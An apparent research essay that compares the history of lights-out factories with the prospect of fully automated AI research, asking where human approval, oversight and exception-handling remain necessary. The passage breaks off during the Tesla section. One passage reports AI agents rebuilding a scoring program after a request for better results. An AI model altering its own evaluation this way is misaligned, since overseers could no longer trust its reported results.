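# Which bottlenecks keep humans necessary in automated AI research: what the record of fully automated factories suggests

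## What would it mean for a factory or an AI lab to run without people?

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. These systems write code, run experiments and sometimes propose what to try next, and each better model can take over a little more of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. People still do much of the other work. Nobody has yet run an AI lab without people, so there is no record of which jobs would be automated last.

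For more than forty years, manufacturers have tried to take people off the factory floor. Some succeeded within narrow limits, while others spent heavily and then brought workers back. The tasks that stayed manual in those plants may hint at which tasks will still need people in AI research. The comparison may also mislead, since assembling a car has little in common with training a model. "Without people" needs a definition first, because the phrase covers several quite different situations.

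### Dark factories

Lights-out production runs for a stated period with nobody on the factory floor, and gets its name because machines can work in the dark. The engineering company Siemens promises "zero human intervention onsite" in *Lights-out factory*, a page for potential customers. That promise covers only the site itself, since the same page describes people who watch the plant remotely, receive alerts from its software and step in when needed.

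The stated period matters just as much. A worker in a machine shop might load metal blanks at six in the evening and go home. The machines cut parts all night, and at six in the morning someone comes back to take out the finished parts, measure a few, replace the worn cutting tools and load more metal. The shop has run lights-out for twelve hours, but it would soon stop if nobody came back. A plant that needs no people would have to load itself, change its own tools, repair its own breakdowns and refit itself whenever the product changed. That is a far bigger achievement, and you can't tell the two apart from a photograph of a dark hall.

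According to Siemens, lights-out production suits simple mass production of a standard product on a fixed schedule, and gets harder as products grow more complex and come in more variants. For manufacturers of these harder products, Siemens suggests a "lights-sparse" factory, where only certain areas or phases run without a crew. Siemens sells automation software and has reason to play such problems down, so I would trust this admission more than the benefits it lists.

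The useful questions about any dark factory story, including the famous one about the Japanese robot maker FANUC, are how long the floor stayed empty and who came in afterwards.

### The research loop, stage by stage

The research loop is the cycle in which an AI developer chooses a problem, designs and runs experiments, judges the results and builds the next model. There is no standard way to divide it up. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses four stages: ideas, experimental design, running experiments and analysis. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, instead divides the work into tasks for research scientists and tasks for research engineers. Neither scheme includes approving a finished model as a separate stage, so a fuller list is useful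 here.

AI research starts with choosing a problem. The choice can be as small as which of two tricks to test this afternoon. Senior people make larger choices, such as what the team should build next quarter, an example from *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how it uses its own Claude models. People in the field use the term "research taste" for skill in choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and when to stop.

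Designing the experiment means turning the idea into a test that the idea could fail. Someone has to decide what to vary, what to hold fixed, which data to use and how large a model to use. Tests on small models take less compute but may reveal little about what works in the largest models.

Then comes the code: the experiment itself, the datasets, the simulated environments in which models practise, and a great deal of debugging.

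Running the experiment is sometimes as simple as starting the program. Large training runs, however, spread across many machines, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe monitoring them as tricky work that relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Since a frontier run can take three months or more, an unnoticed fault gets expensive.

Interpreting results means working out why the numbers came out as they did. A surprising score may be a discovery or a bug. Checking is a separate job, though the same person often does both. It means finding out whether the code did what its author intended and whether the gain survives a second test. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that people may shift towards this kind of checking as AI takes over earlier stages.

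Approval comes next. For the loop, the decision to let a new model work on the company's own research matters more than the later decision to release it to the public. Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models internally before releasing them. A model could in principle help to build its successor without ever being released.

Finally, all of this needs chips and electricity. Toner and colleagues class buying and managing hardware as a supporting function, like raising money and running the office. But their definition of AI research and development also includes designing and manufacturing better hardware, so the boundary is a little blurry even within one report. The boundary matters because improved software can go back into research almost at once, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.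 A lab with no staff that kept training models on the chips it already had would resemble the machine shop that runs at night on metal someone loaded at six.

### Recursive self-improvement and the human-free loop

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which then do the same. Toner and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, an early computer scientist who wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

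*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) calls improvement "recursive" only when the means of improving also get better, so that gains can compound. A model that improves its own essay by revising it five times doesn't meet this definition, because it is no better at revising. Chen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveys the range from this kind of bounded self-refinement to autonomous research loops.

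A human-free loop is a research loop that continues through successive models with no human work or approval. Some definitions equate this with recursive self-improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, uses that term for full automation that needs no human intervention. Anthropic defines it by capability, as a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. But in the future Anthropic sketches for such systems, people still work on oversight, validation and verification, so recursive self-improvement in this sense could happen in a lab with many human staff.

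The reverse can happen too. A loop might run with nobody in it and get nowhere much. Toner and colleagues describe a "fizzle", in which AI does more and more of the research but each round yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts this into a mathematical model of the whole research system, with three main quantities:

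- the realized gain, g, which is how much a more capable AI raises later research productivity once losses along the way have taken their share
- frontier hardness, σ, which is how quickly further improvements become harder to find as capability advances
- the delay, τ, between an improvement and its return as greater research capability

A highly autonomous workflow can still do badly in this model. It does not close the loop if its outputs fail evaluation, are unsafe to execute, or never become part of the successor.

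### Three ways to need a person

People can be necessary to do a task, to handle exceptions, or to set goals and give approval. Each of these needs takes a different change to remove.

Some tasks still need people because machines do them worse or at greater cost, such as threading cables through a car body. In AI research, the clearest current example is judgment about goals, where Anthropic reports that large gaps persist between Claude and skilled people. A good enough machine ends this kind of need, but the list of tasks can grow. In what Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central however much work they hand over.

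An exception is an event that the automated process was not designed to handle, such as a part arriving bent or an update breaking the training software. The person who deals with exceptions may have nothing to do on an ordinary day, so the percentage of work automated is a poor guide to whether the process can run without that person. If a production line jams once a week and only a human can clear it, the line needs a human even if machines do 99.9% of the work.

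Software exceptions may be easier to handle than bent parts. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work normally takes two or three days. This is one anecdote from the company that sells the model, and it still involved an engineer, who pointed Claude at the problem.

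Goals and approval are a different case, because a person may be involved simply because somebody wants one there. In the virtual cell campaign, which used AI agents for a month of biological modelling, a person could at one point contribute little more than a request for better results, leaving the method open. The agents then compared their local scores with the official ones, worked out why the two disagreed and rebuilt the scoring program.

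Rules can also make human approval necessary. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluation of AI systems before companies deploy them internally, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues raise the possibility of mandatory minimum levels of human involvement. Such a law would still apply however capable AI systems became. But a company in a hurry could quickly drop a voluntary sign-off, whether or not its models were ready, and Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can.

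Real jobs often mix these. An engineer who reviews code before it goes live performs a task, catching mistakes, and also gives approval, taking responsibility for the change. Machines are getting better at the task. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and calculated that an automated Claude reviewer would have spotted about one in three of them. If the automated reviewer became perfect, the engineer would no longer be needed to catch mistakes but would still be needed to approve the change.

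### Slowing the loop and staffing it

A bottleneck can slow the research loop without keeping a single person in it. Suppose AI systems did every job in a lab but had enough chips for only ten experiments a day. The other ideas would queue. Progress might be miserable, and hiring people would not help, because people would need the same chips. In Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, computing power and the discovery of more efficient algorithms set the pace. Similarly, if each new model needed a fresh three-month training run, the loop could turn at most four times a year however many people worked there. (Developers can get round this in part by improving an existing model after its main training.)

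The opposite case is an executive who takes ten minutes to approve each new model. The approval adds almost no delay, but the loop still includes a person.

Chan, Winter and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an AI-driven acceleration: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time. Only the hard-to-automate tasks clearly keep people necessary. Data limits might too, because models have learned partly from demonstrations by human experts, who have to supply more as long as models need them. That need is fading in mathematics and coding, where models increasingly learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check.

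Some bottlenecks both keep humans necessary and slow the work. Anthropic reports that human code review has become one at the company, now that Claude helps its engineers produce much more code. At least under current practice, that code has to wait for a human reviewer.

Scarce chips might also keep people necessary indirectly. Toner and colleagues include allocating computing power in the tasks of research scientists. When chips are scarce, a badly chosen experiment is a greater loss, so good human judgment is more valuable, but only while it is better than the machine's. A forecast that chips will limit AI progress therefore doesn't imply that researchers will keep their jobs.

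### Why look at factories at all?

There is little direct evidence on which research tasks will be the last to be automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues say they lack empirical data on it. Toner and colleagues found a further problem at their workshop, where people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. When the second group saw a fundamental barrier, the first group saw a software tool that nobody had built yet.

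Reference-class forecasting is one way to approach a case that is hard to judge from its own details. The forecaster finds similar past cases, starts from how they turned out, and then adjusts for what is special about the new case. A city planning a railway, for instance, would first look up how far over budget comparable railways went, and only then consider its own engineers' estimate. The method's weakness is that a different choice of comparable cases can give a different answer, and it is easy to choose the cases that support what you already believe.

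AI research has several possible precedents. Toner and colleagues report that some observers compare AI tools to modern programming languages or the spreadsheet, which changed the work but left people in charge of it. Chan, Winter and colleagues draw on fields such as agriculture and drug development, where steady progress has required ever more research labour. That comparison is useful for judging the speed of progress, but of little use for judging who is still needed.

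Factories provide more direct evidence on that. Their owners often tried to remove people entirely, and when they failed they had to bring workers back at visible cost. A production line is also a chain of dependent steps, like the research loop, so one step that is hard to automate can hold up everything after it. But a welding robot does not design a better welding robot, and software has no bent parts. Those differences could invalidate the comparison. Testing whether they do requires first deriving definite predictions from the factory record, then comparing them with the evidence from AI labs.

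## Which factories have run without people, and what did people still do?

Several factories have run through the night with nobody on the floor, though all of them still had staff. One belongs to FANUC, which makes robots, electric motors and machine-tool controllers at the foot of Mount Fuji and says its equipment can run unattended for a month. Accounts of when this dark factory started differ by about twenty years.

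### FANUC

AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021) repeats the usual account that FANUC has operated a lights-out factory since 2001, and that the factory builds about 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. Industrial Automation India's *FANUC* (2026) puts the start in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

Reports from the time support the earlier date. According to the chronology on FANUC's website, the Fuji Factory was finished in 1980. In May 1981 a spokesman said the human staff were there for only eight hours a day. For the other sixteen, the robots worked with "just one employee watching on video cameras", as Cooper reported in *Brother Robot*. *The practical approach to an unmanned FMS operation* (Kobayashi and Inaba, 1982) also described unmanned machining there as already in operation.

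The spokesman added that FANUC had developed a robot to replace the only night worker. Six years later, Fortune's *Japan's Robot King Wins Again* (1987) reported that a human controller at a TV screen still supervised the night's production of machine tool parts.

The month-long claim is newer. FANUC's chronology has an entry for 2002 about robot cells, small groups of machines that robots load and unload, which made 720 hours of continuous unmanned operation possible. That is exactly 30 days, so the claim probably comes from this entry. But the entry is about what certain cells could do, not about a whole factory that nobody entered for a month.

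The 2001 date may only be when FANUC made its lights-out methods public. Machine Design's *Barely There* (2023) says it did so that year, and quotes a manager at the company's American branch who traces the groundwork to the 1980s. The best reading is that FANUC was machining parts overnight with one person watching by 1981, and from 2002 had equipment that could run unattended for a month.

The figure of 50 robots a day is also either long out of date or limited to a single production line. Cooper put the plant's output in 1981 at 350 robots a month, or about 12 a day. By the time FANUC built its 750,000th robot, it was making around 8,000 a month, according to the International Federation of Robotics, or more than 250 a day.

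FANUC extended automation from machining to assembly. *Fanuc combines machining and assembly in FMS* (1983) describes a new factory where robots tended the machine tools and assembled servo motors, the precise motors that move a robot's joints. FANUC redesigned the motors with far fewer parts so that robots could assemble them. It later redesigned a motor controller in the same way, cutting its parts from 1,070 to 573 and eliminating every cable. Robots then assembled the controller in six minutes, down from 90. *Direct input and output system* argues that reports on FANUC focus on the robots and overlook the system for moving materials, without which the factory could not have run unmanned.

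FANUC's motor plant, which Fortune calls "fully automated", still had 70 workers alongside 130 robots. It made 18,000 motors a month with about a tenth of the workers a conventional plant would need.

FANUC seems to have used a stricter standard later. Its *Full Automation Using ROBOTS* calls a sheet metal factory that opened in 2000 the company's "first attempt at full automation". The factory cuts, bends, welds and paints the cabinets that hold robot controllers. Its first building had clumsy parts handling and minor stoppages. For a second building in 2011, FANUC changed the layout and gave the robots cameras, and for a third in 2016 it added more automatic inspection. When FANUC renewed the first building in 2022, it still aimed to run for long hours "with minimal staff".

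The people who remain at FANUC design and program the production systems, do preventive maintenance and supervise, according to Industrial Automation India. That article is very favorable, and FANUC sells automation, but the list of jobs fits what the older reports describe.

### How a machine shop runs overnight

Most lights-out production is more ordinary than FANUC's: a machine shop left to cut metal overnight. Fabco-Air, a Florida company that makes pneumatic actuators and valves, had done this for 18 years when Machine Design described its routine in 2023. It goes roughly like this:

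1. During the day shift, machinists set up each computer-controlled lathe for the part it will make and prove that the set-up works.
2. They fill a magazine with metal bars, enough to last until someone comes back. A feeder pushes each bar into the lathe as the previous one runs out.
3. After everyone has left, a robot takes each finished part from the lathe and shows it to a camera system, which checks the dimensions.
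4. As a tool wears down, the controller shifts its position to compensate. If a tool breaks, the system can stop the lathe, or let it carry on and keep the suspect parts separate.
5. A fault shows up on an app on the operator's phone, and the operator decides whether to go back in. If the lathe had only two more hours of metal left anyway, it isn't worth the drive.

The phone app is an improvement on the system used about fifteen years earlier, when each machine had an automatic dialler that woke an employee, who then had to come in and restart it.

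Bars are easy to feed into a machine, but someone first has to fasten a casting or a block of metal into a fixture, which holds it in a known position. The placing must be exact because the part, the tool, the machine and the program all have to line up (Whitney, 2004, *Flexible Manufacturing Systems*, MIT lecture slides). Workers can do the fastening away from the machine while it cuts something else.

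Sometimes machines sit idle only because one small job still needs a person. At Athena 3D, an Arizona 3D-printing company with up to 16 printers, each printer used to finish its job in the evening and stay idle until someone changed the print bed in the morning. A robot arm now swaps the beds. Machine Design reports that the company makes twice as many parts and that its technicians have moved to quality control, maintenance and managing the process.

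The Japanese machine tool maker Yamazaki, now Yamazaki Mazak, was running whole plants overnight by 1981. That November, its marketing manager described the routine at Oguchi to Hazelhurst in *Japan builds factory with no workers*. Six men worked the first shift and six the second, and from midnight the plant ran for eight hours with nobody in it. Time's *Brave new world at the factory* describes a Yamazaki plant in Nagoya at midnight, where eight-ton castings moved about in the dark and the only worker was a night watchman with a flashlight.

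Whitney, who visited Mazak in 1991, found that the factory made shallower cuts at lower speeds at night, because broken tools were the main obstacle to running unattended. Slower cutting somewhat reduced hourly output, but the machines would otherwise have been idle. Mazak also divided the factory into simple cells with identical machines and identical sets of tools.

The plant could also stop if something went wrong. A technician at Oguchi explained that the computers would first have the robots try to fix a fault and, if that failed, would shut down the line. This makes it much easier to leave a factory empty overnight than it sounds, because the machines only have to detect a problem and wait safely until morning, and the owner loses a few hours of production.

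### Japan and the United States

Flexible manufacturing systems offer a partial test of whether the right machines are enough for lights-out production, because companies in Japan, the United States and Europe all bought them in the 1970s and 1980s. In these systems, automatic transport carries parts between computer-controlled machine tools, which can switch from one part to another by changing programs.

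In 1986 Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School argued that American firms used flexible manufacturing systems less flexibly than Japanese firms did, and that this hurt American manufacturing. Whitney, who summarizes the argument, doubts that the difference mattered so much. Whitney thinks flexible systems turned out to be a niche technology that works well when companies limit what they expect it to do.

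A separate international data set gives Jaikumar some support. Tchijov (1989), in *FMS in Use*, compared 167 Japanese systems with 137 American ones, among others:

| Average per system | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $7.8 million | $11.7 million |
| Parts per batch | 104 | 128 |
| Factor by which the system cut staff | 6 | 4.7 |
| Factor by which it cut lead time, Japan only | 6.8 | – |

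The Japanese systems were cheaper, worked in somewhat smaller batches and saved more labour. But Tchijov found that the main user countries barely differed in how many products each system made, with averages between 172 and 182. The American average includes some very elaborate aerospace systems. The comparison doesn't break down unattended hours by country, so it can't show that the same machines ran alone in Japan and needed people to watch them in America.

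Two systems from one American builder, Sundstrand, come closer to a fair test. The first, for Ingersoll-Rand, had six machines around a conveyor loop. Each machine had a place for one part to wait before cutting and another for one to wait after. Whitney reports that the system "basically ran itself", which is a looser standard than running with nobody on the floor. The next, for Caterpillar, had twelve machines in a line and two carriers sharing a single rail. It left out the waiting places to save about $75,000 each, and nobody had worked out what problems this would cause. Whitney classes it as a failure. The outcomes differed because of the layout and how much each company was trying to do at once.

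Location was not decisive either. In the mid-1980s, nobody was in Mazak's Kentucky plant from midnight to eight in the morning, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Employees Exit but Work Goes On*. Mazak had brought its way of running a factory along with its machines, so this example fits the view that how a factory was run mattered more than its equipment, though it is only one plant.

### Shavers, chips and phones

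Philips makes about 15 million electric razors a year in an almost completely automated plant in Drachten, the Netherlands. IMTS, a manufacturing technology trade show, says that people there do only quality assurance. This most likely describes just the people beside the production line, because somebody has to repair the machines, and IMTS itself says that even fully autonomous factories need staff for maintenance and exceptions. IMTS doesn't say how many people work at the plant or how long it runs unattended.

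Semiconductor fabs, the plants that make computer chips, often appear in the same lists. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* mentions that Samsung and TSMC run heavily automated systems, and includes chipmaking among the standardized processes where automation has gone furthest. It does not cover how many people work in a fab or how long one can run without them, so fabs are weak evidence here.

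Phones seem harder to make without people, because they have small parts, tight tolerances and frequent new models. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing, in 2024, and claims about how automated it is have since become more modest. New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year* reported that no humans worked on the production lines. Lam (2025), in *No lights, no workers*, said the plant operated around the clock "without any human presence". Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, described it as 100% automated in key stages only. SlashGear reports that the whole line is 81% automated and that a few people still do jobs such as supervision and maintenance.

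These claims can all be loosely true at once if the remaining 19% lies outside the "key stages". SlashGear doesn't explain whether the 81% refers to steps, machines or hours of work. None of those is a count of the people who work there.

The speed claims have the same problem. SlashGear corrects Xiaomi's claim of one phone per second to one every 3.15 seconds. That figure is the number of seconds in a year divided by ten million phones, which Lam gives as the plant's capacity. So it probably describes what the factory could make if it never stopped, not its measured output. Duc's figure of one phone every six seconds would mean about half as many phones, if it refers to the whole plant.

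A group from Tsinghua University (2025) toured Xiaomi's phone line in April 2025 and reported that automated maintenance was reducing manual oversight, which implies that some remained. Xiaomi has since started making air conditioners in Wuhan, one every 6.5 seconds. All About Industries reports that the Wuhan plant still has workers and engineers, though very few.

### How many people were left?

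The most impressive staff numbers, such as the twelve men at Oguchi, cover only the people who run the line. Another example is a FANUC machine shop in the 1980s, which the University of Texas at Austin describes as having 19 workers by day and one at night. Neither factory's count includes the engineers who designed the system or the people who sold its products.

Kemelhor's *Manufacturing Automation in Japan* describes a similar plant, Mazak's newer factory at Minokamo. Kemelhor, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, toured it in February 1986. It had about 60 machine tools and 30 robots, and very few people on the floor. One operator ran the computer room during the first two shifts. The third shift and Sundays were completely unmanned. The plant still employed about 300 people, 60 of them engineers.

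| Plant | What it makes | Time without people on the floor | Staff and their jobs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC, Fuji, 1981–87 | Robots, motors, machine tool parts | 16 hours a day in 1981, with one person on cameras | About 1,700 at the whole complex in 1987, including roughly 400 production workers; the rest in research, administration and sales | Company statements to Cooper and Fortune |
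| FANUC robot cells, from 2002 | Varies by cell | Up to 720 hours | No headcount; design, programming, maintenance, supervision | Company claim, with jobs from Industrial Automation India |
| Yamazaki, Oguchi, 1981 | Machine tools and lathes | 8 hours a night | 12 over two shifts, four of them computer technicians; operating crew only | Company statements to Hazelhurst |
| Mazak, Minokamo, 1986 | Several kinds of lathe and milling machine, 250 a month | Third shift and Sundays | About 300 in the whole plant, 60 of them engineers | Outside visit by Kemelhor |
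| Fabco-Air, Florida, 2023 | Many custom valves and actuators in small numbers | Nights and weekends | No headcount; set-up, maintenance, answering alerts | Company account in Machine Design |
| Philips, Drachten | Shavers, about 15 million a year | No figure | No headcount; quality assurance | Brief secondhand account by IMTS |
| Xiaomi, Changping, 2024–26 | Flagship phones, often changing models | "24/7" in some press reports | No headcount; supervision and maintenance | Press reports of company claims, including SlashGear |

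Only one row rests on an outsider's visit, and visits are limited evidence too. Kemelhor was on an organized study tour. In *More Robots = More Jobs*, Anderson (2014) describes seeing FANUC's factories at an open house for more than 4,000 customers, where the company was showing its latest products. In 1976 Whitney and a colleague toured PRISMA, a much-praised automated system in East Germany. They saw stacks of finished parts at one end, almost no raw castings at the other, and half-machined rejects on the floor. The colleague politely called the system impressive, but the general manager answered "No!" when the colleague asked whether they planned to build any more.

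Still, the reports agree fairly well that the remaining people set up the work, maintained the equipment, improved the system and dealt with exceptions. Yamafuji visited seven plants to study the exceptions and found that even where machines did all the direct work, people had to stay nearby to clear small jams, often in the parts feeders. Yamafuji called this job "a human island" and was confident that intelligent robots could take it over.

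Kemelhor also saw factories that still needed people for final assembly. At Seiko's clock plant in Ishioka, lathes made metal parts 24 hours a day, seven days a week, with someone occasionally there to change a tool. Workers then fitted the finished movements into their cases by hand. At Nissan, robots welded about 3,000 spots on each car body, but people still did much of the final assembly.

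## What happened when companies tried to automate assembly completely?

Car makers automated metal cutting long before they tried to automate final assembly. In 1951 Ford began making engines in Cleveland on a line of linked machines nearly 400 metres long. Jürgens reports in *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers* that the line performed hundreds of operations on each engine block and needed only one supervisor and two maintenance workers. Thirty years later, people still did more than 95% of final assembly across the world's car industry.

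Final assembly was the obvious next target for automation because it was among the slowest and most expensive parts of a car plant. Volkswagen and General Motors (GM) tried to automate it in the 1980s, and Tesla tried again in 2017. The companies removed some of the machines and kept others, and two of the plants ended up with more robots than they had started with. The usual story, that the robots failed and the workers came back, is too simple.

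### Volkswagen's Hall 54

Volkswagen opened Hall 54 at its main plant in Wolfsburg in 1983. The company aimed to automate 25% of the final assembly of the Golf and Jetta, and managers saw that as only a beginning, according to Heßler's *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (2014).

Managers thought Japanese rivals were ahead because they automated more, which was mostly wrong for final assembly. A delegation had come back from Japan impressed by the number of robots, and in 1981 Volkswagen's head of investment planning said the company had to catch up. But even in 1993, only about 10% of final assembly was automated on the most automated lines of nine Japanese car makers, according to figures that Jürgens cites. Japanese body shops were full of robots, and they may have been what impressed the visitors.

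In Hall 54, workers first assembled components into larger modules. Most cars then passed through a fully automated zone called the Technical Center, while special versions went down a separate manual line. The machines in the Technical Center fitted almost everything that goes onto a car from outside. They tightened screws, put on drive belts, bent the brake lines into shape and mounted the engine, gearbox, fuel tank, battery and exhaust. Finally, they laid the spare wheel in the back and closed the tailgate.

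Heßler calls these machines robots, but Jürgens found that robots made up as little as 2.5% of the automation equipment. Much of the rest was transfer machines, rows of fixed equipment in which each piece does one job and passes the car along. Engineers can reprogram a robot to make a new movement, but they may have to rebuild a transfer machine to change what it does.

The hall employed about 4,000 people, compared with the 5,000 the old methods had needed. To keep the automated equipment running, Volkswagen gave 85 line controllers 18 months of training in diagnosing faults and assigned another 130 people to maintenance and repair. A further 60 workers only placed parts into machines by hand, which annoyed the works council.

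The lines stopped constantly, though Volkswagen had expected faults to be rare, and engineers nicknamed the place "Hölle 54", or Hell 54. A production engineer explained that the robots worked only if everything fitted to a tenth of a millimetre, and often it didn't, because the press, body and paint shops had never needed to be that accurate. A person can throw away a badly cut screw and take another, but the machine drove it in anyway. The automatic monitoring then lit a red lamp and stopped the process, and somebody had to come and work out what was wrong.

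Jürgens thinks that a slower problem, customers' demand for more models and options, did more damage. The planners had badly underestimated how fast that variety would grow. The fixed machines could handle only a little of it, so Volkswagen had to restructure the hall within a few years of opening it.

Hall 54 missed its productivity and cost targets. The size of the loss is unclear. The metalworkers' union IG Metall described an automation drive costing billions, but that drive covered the whole company, including its press, body and paint shops.

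In 1997, after fourteen years, Volkswagen closed the Technical Center and switched to parallel lines that could each build every version of the car. The number of robots rose considerably as they replaced the transfer machines, but the automated share of assembly rose only slightly, to about 33%, and staff numbers did not fall. Volkswagen kept automation but gave up the rigid machines and the plan to automate far more than a quarter of assembly. Folker Weißgerber, one of those mainly responsible for the hall's design, had said in 1993 that trying to perfect Taylorism, the splitting of work into small standard steps, had been a failure.

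### General Motors at Hamtramck

GM started from the same diagnosis and had far more money. Japanese makers had a cost advantage of about $2,000 a car, according to WardsAuto (1999), and Roger Smith, GM's chairman from 1981, expected machines to eliminate it. GM had 302 robots in 1980. By 1984 it was aiming for 14,000 by the end of the decade (Weber, *GM Centennial*, 2008). A year later, GM's head of robot purchasing put the figure at more than 20,000 by 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *GM Venture Now No. 1 in Robotics*, 1985).

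GM's showpiece was its Detroit-Hamtramck plant, which opened in 1985 and cost $500 million, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *GM's Plants*. It had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which are driverless carts that move parts and car bodies. Even so, GM planned from the start for 4,500 workers to build 60 luxury cars an hour there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poletown Becomes Just a Memory* (1985).

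The opening months were chaotic. Robots meant to paint cars sprayed each other, which became the most famous story about the plant. The story appears in *Rude Awakening*, a book by the car industry analyst Maryann Keller, which IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile* (2005) summarizes. Keller also saw lines stand still for hours while technicians looked for software faults, and computers send wrong instructions that put body parts on the wrong cars. The guided vehicles kept breaking down. The monitoring computers produced more data than the workers had time to read, so adjustments to the robots came too late, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Results*.

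Taylor (1992), in *Can GM Remodel Itself?*, wrote that the Hamtramck plant had run at little more than half its capacity ever since it opened. It was planned to build 60 cars an hour, so it fell short by nearly 30. The robots were not to blame for all of that shortfall. GM's share of the American market fell from 46% in 1979 to about 35% in 1991, so by then the plant probably had trouble selling cars as well as making them. IndustryWeek picked Hamtramck as one of its best plants in 1991. The plant manager, Larry Tibbitts, recalled that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology had improved production.

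By 2001, Hamtramck had more than 1,100 robots, four times the original number, along with 3,377 hourly workers, Automotive Design & Production reports. It was building 491 cars a shift, or about 61 an hour if a shift lasted eight hours, so it had reached the speed planned for 1985. The labour needed for each car had fallen from 43.1 hours in 1999 to 30.4. GM's managers credited a system built around the workers, with better training, problem-solving and simple devices to prevent mistakes, such as a lighted button that showed a worker which part to pick.

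GM dropped a more radical plan before it reached the factory floor. For a new family of mid-size cars, it had planned to replace the moving assembly line with guided vehicles carrying each car body between independent work stations. A car with a fault could then wait for repair without holding up the others. But the computers and guided vehicles still had too many bugs, and the cars were going to be late. GM went back to "the most recent production method that worked", a GM source said in The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants*.

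GM came closest to trying lights-out production at a much smaller axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan. From 1986 the plant had more than 50 robots and was supposed to run with 42 hourly workers on two shifts and nobody on the third. In tests, it could switch from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes, but it never ran lights-out. GM closed it in 1992, though Weber reports that other GM plants took over some of its techniques.

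GM's most productive American plant, NUMMI in Fremont, California, was one of its least automated. NUMMI was a joint venture that Toyota managed in an old GM factory. GM's two newest automated plants had more staff and lower productivity than many older factories owned by its American rivals, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

### What GM's $90 billion bought

The $90 billion that GM invested over ten years covered much more than automation, but it is often cited as the cost of the company's automation drive. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016), for example, describes it as the amount GM invested in a quest for factories without people.

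Taylor puts GM's 1980s spending on new plants, equipment and acquisitions at $90 billion, but not all of that went toward automating car plants. GM spent $77 billion on plants and equipment. It also paid $2.5 billion for EDS, a computer services company, and $5.2 billion for Hughes Aircraft, which Taylor expected to eventually cost another $2.6 billion.

The $77 billion is close to GM's own figures. In 1986 its finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said that GM had spent $45 billion on the car business since 1980 and planned to spend another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989. The two amounts add up to just under $80 billion. Smith added that the planned spending alone could have bought both Toyota and Nissan at recent market prices, as the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution* recounts.

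It is much harder to say how much of the $77 billion went on automation. Taylor writes that GM spent it to reduce labour costs, and the Tuck School of Business writes that most of GM's capital spending went on factory automation, but neither gives a breakdown. Plants and equipment normally include land, buildings, presses, paint shops and the tooling for each new model, most of which a car maker has to buy however many people it employs.

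Robot sales allow a rough check on how much of GM's spending went to robots. American customers bought $395 million of robots in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times, and $483 million in 1985, according to Tech Monitor (1987). GM accounted for about 40% of the market, so it would have spent around $350 million on robots in those two years. That is a little under 2% of its total spending of about $19 billion over the same period.

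A second estimate uses the number of robots. Spot-welding robots cost about $120,000 each before competition brought the price down to $70,000. If GM had bought 20,000 robots at the higher price, it would have paid $2.4 billion, or about 3% of the $77 billion. Hamtramck's 260 robots would have cost $31 million at that price, about 6% of the plant's cost.

Besides robots, automation required spending on guided vehicles, automatic presses, control computers, software and the engineering needed to make them work together. The total could easily have been several times the cost of the robots, but it can't have been $90 billion, because that figure also includes an aircraft company and many ordinary buildings.

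Even so, GM clearly got poor value. Some of the robots from the mid-1980s were still standing unused in 1992. An internal analysis found that 20 of GM's car assembly plants needed an average of 35.7 hours of labour per car, compared with 21.6 at Ford. Taylor blames GM for not training workers to use the equipment and for not designing cars that robots could easily put together. FANUC, which supplied most of GM's robots through a joint venture, had redesigned its own motors to make them easy for robots to assemble.

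### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla later bought the NUMMI plant in Fremont, and in 2017 it began building the Model 3 there with far more automation than Toyota had ever used. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wanted no people in the production line itself because "otherwise you drop to people speed" (quoted by BGR). Tesla's original deadline for reaching 5,000 cars a week was the end of 2017.

Tesla automated several steps of final assembly that other car makers usually left at least partly to people. Machines joined the battery pack and drive unit to the body, and installed the instrument panel, seats and wheels. Tesla argued that automating these jobs also made the factory safer, because they were awkward and tiring for workers. A large network of conveyor belts carried parts to the line, and other automated lines assembled the battery modules.

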